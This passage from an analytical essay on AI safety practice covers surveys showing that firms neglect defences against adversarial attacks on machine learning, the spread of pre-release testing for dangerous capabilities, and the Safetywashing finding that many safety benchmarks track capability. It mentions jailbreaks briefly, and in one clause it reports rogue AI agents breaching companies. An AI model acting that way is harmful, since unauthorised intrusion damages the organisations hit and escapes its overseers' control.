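Companies did far less. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft study, drew on interviews with staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried about phishing and malware and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers. Almost none had tested their models against attacks before release,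 and none monitored for attacks afterwards. Their employers had other priorities and often had not made anyone clearly responsible for defending the models.

The practitioners had some reason to be relaxed about attacks on machine learning. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 of them for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). About 17% said that one of their AI systems had been circumvented, but only five people (3.6%) described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three of the five cases involved fooling a trained model, and in two of those the respondents doubted it was deliberate. Organisations that had experienced or expected a circumvention had more protective measures.

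Researchers had also studied attacks that are hard to carry out. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asked them to give at least one realistic example of each kind of attack they studied for security reasons. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all six of the most studied attacks were possible in practice. But research on attacks often assumed that attackers could query a model far more often, or change far more of its training data, than companies allow.

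Education may matter too. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that concern about attacks was associated with education in security but not with education in machine learning. They surveyed only 12 people, so this is weak evidence, though it fits what Mink and colleagues heard in their interviews.

This case is the most like Bayesian deep learning of the three. Mink and colleagues note that defences with formal guarantees often reduce accuracy and may require larger models, and a company benefits from them only if someone attacks. Researchers also could not offer a finished solution. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes slow progress even on toy problems such as small changes to images, and argues that language models have made the problems harder to define, solve and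 evaluate.

The European Union's AI Act has added to outside pressure since the early surveys by requiring security assessments. The surveys also provide little information about the companies that build leading chatbots. Those companies have an obvious reason to care about jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, because users constantly try them and publish the results.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

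In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that further progress could give models dangerous abilities, such as hacking or skilled manipulation. They concluded that developers need to test what a model can do and whether it tends to use its abilities for harm, and to use the results when deciding about training, release and security. Sebastian Farquhar also worked on semantic entropy, and his coauthors included Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on Bayesian guardrails, and Paul Christiano, who also worked on human feedback.

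Companies adopted the idea within a year. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safety measures to the results of such tests. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The British and American governments both set up testing institutes in 2023.

The American institute continued under a new government as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so every major American developer now takes part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the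 models can do.

An executive order in June 2026 then asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government has up to 30 days to review a model, but the order gives it no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalised the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It did not publish the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders cannot check what the tests cover or what happens when a model does badly.

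The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

Outside pressure clearly mattered more for pre-release testing than it did for human feedback. The commercial benefit is indirect, since a company that cooperates may avoid stricter rules and win government customers. The burden is also small, because a test can delay a release but doesn't make the product slower or less accurate. The result goes to people who already have to decide whether to release the model, whereas an uncertainty estimate for each answer often doesn't reach anyone who has a decision to make with it.

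### Safety that comes with scale

Larger models do better on many safety tests without anyone working on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how common this is. The title refers to presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. One co-author, Dan Hendrycks, had earlier included calibration in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning in a table B, with one row per model and one column per test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the weighted combination of tests along which the models varied most, called the first principal component:

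capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in the 26 chat models' test results. Ren and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test, with safety tests scored so that higher means safer. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

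| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists the attack | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

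The correlation between calibration and capability, measured here by plain accuracy, depended on the calibration metric. The Brier score had a correlation with accuracy of 95.5% for language models and 98.5% for image classifiers. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is similar to the ECE but squares the gaps before averaging, had correlations of only 20.1% and 15.2%.

The difference comes from the Brier score's refinement term, which the RMS calibration error leaves out. Suppose model A is right on 90% of questions and always states 80% confidence, while model B is right on 60% and always states 60%. A's squared calibration error is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10. B is perfectly calibrated, but its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.24, which is worse. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier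 score for comparing calibration methods on one model, but think it is highly misleading for comparing different models.

If a larger model would score better on a safety measure anyway, a developer who already plans to train one has little reason to adopt a separate method for improving that score. A researcher may also spend two years on such a method and then see the next model outperform it. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. Dangerous knowledge is one such problem, which helps explain why testing for it has continued to attract money and staff.

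This accounts for only part of the neglect of uncertainty estimates. By the RMS measure, calibration does not reliably improve with scale and was worse in chat models than in base models, so by Ren and colleagues' reasoning it deserved separate effort. They report that people usually object that calibration is too easy or not important enough to work on. Temperature scaling somewhat supports the first objection, at least on familiar inputs. Ren and colleagues did not study anomaly detection, which matters more to the original safety argument.

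The metric that Ren and colleagues prefer shares a weakness with the ECE, in that both would give a perfect score to the forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain. The refinement term they want to remove partly measures whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers Ren and colleagues criticise can fairly reply that some of the tests were never meant as safety scores. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was designed to study how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, so the high correlation between a model's capability and its own score is unsurprising. Alignment researchers can add that testing whether people like a chatbot's answers cannot detect an agent that has learned the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues agree that current alignment tests miss such cases, but they think developers will advertise the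 scores as evidence of safety anyway. They point out that Google DeepMind reported a bias test of this kind as a safety metric.

A correlation across models also can't show what caused the improvement. In InstructGPT, tuning did more for people's preferences than a hundredfold increase in size. All 26 chat models had already had some tuning of this general kind, so the correlation between size and preference among them doesn't show that size alone would have been enough. However, Ren and colleagues found a similar but weaker correlation (64%) among base models on MT-Bench.

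### How far four cases can be compared

Bayesian deep learning and these three lines of work were chosen as cases after their outcomes were known, so it is easy to find a pattern that fits them. Low cost, commercial benefit, outside pressure and a person ready to act on the result could each explain adoption. These four factors alone can combine in 16 ways, and four cases can cover at most four of them. Human feedback was both inexpensive and profitable, so it is impossible to tell from its history whether either would have been enough alone. The cases also influenced one another, since many of the same people worked on several of them.

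The evidence of adoption also differs. For robustness, it comes from interviews and surveys at ordinary companies, mostly before chatbots became common, while for dangerous-capability testing it comes from agreements with five of the world's richest AI developers. If Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked their 28 organisations whether they tested for dangerous capabilities, almost all would probably have said no, which would have been sensible for a company that predicts crop yields.
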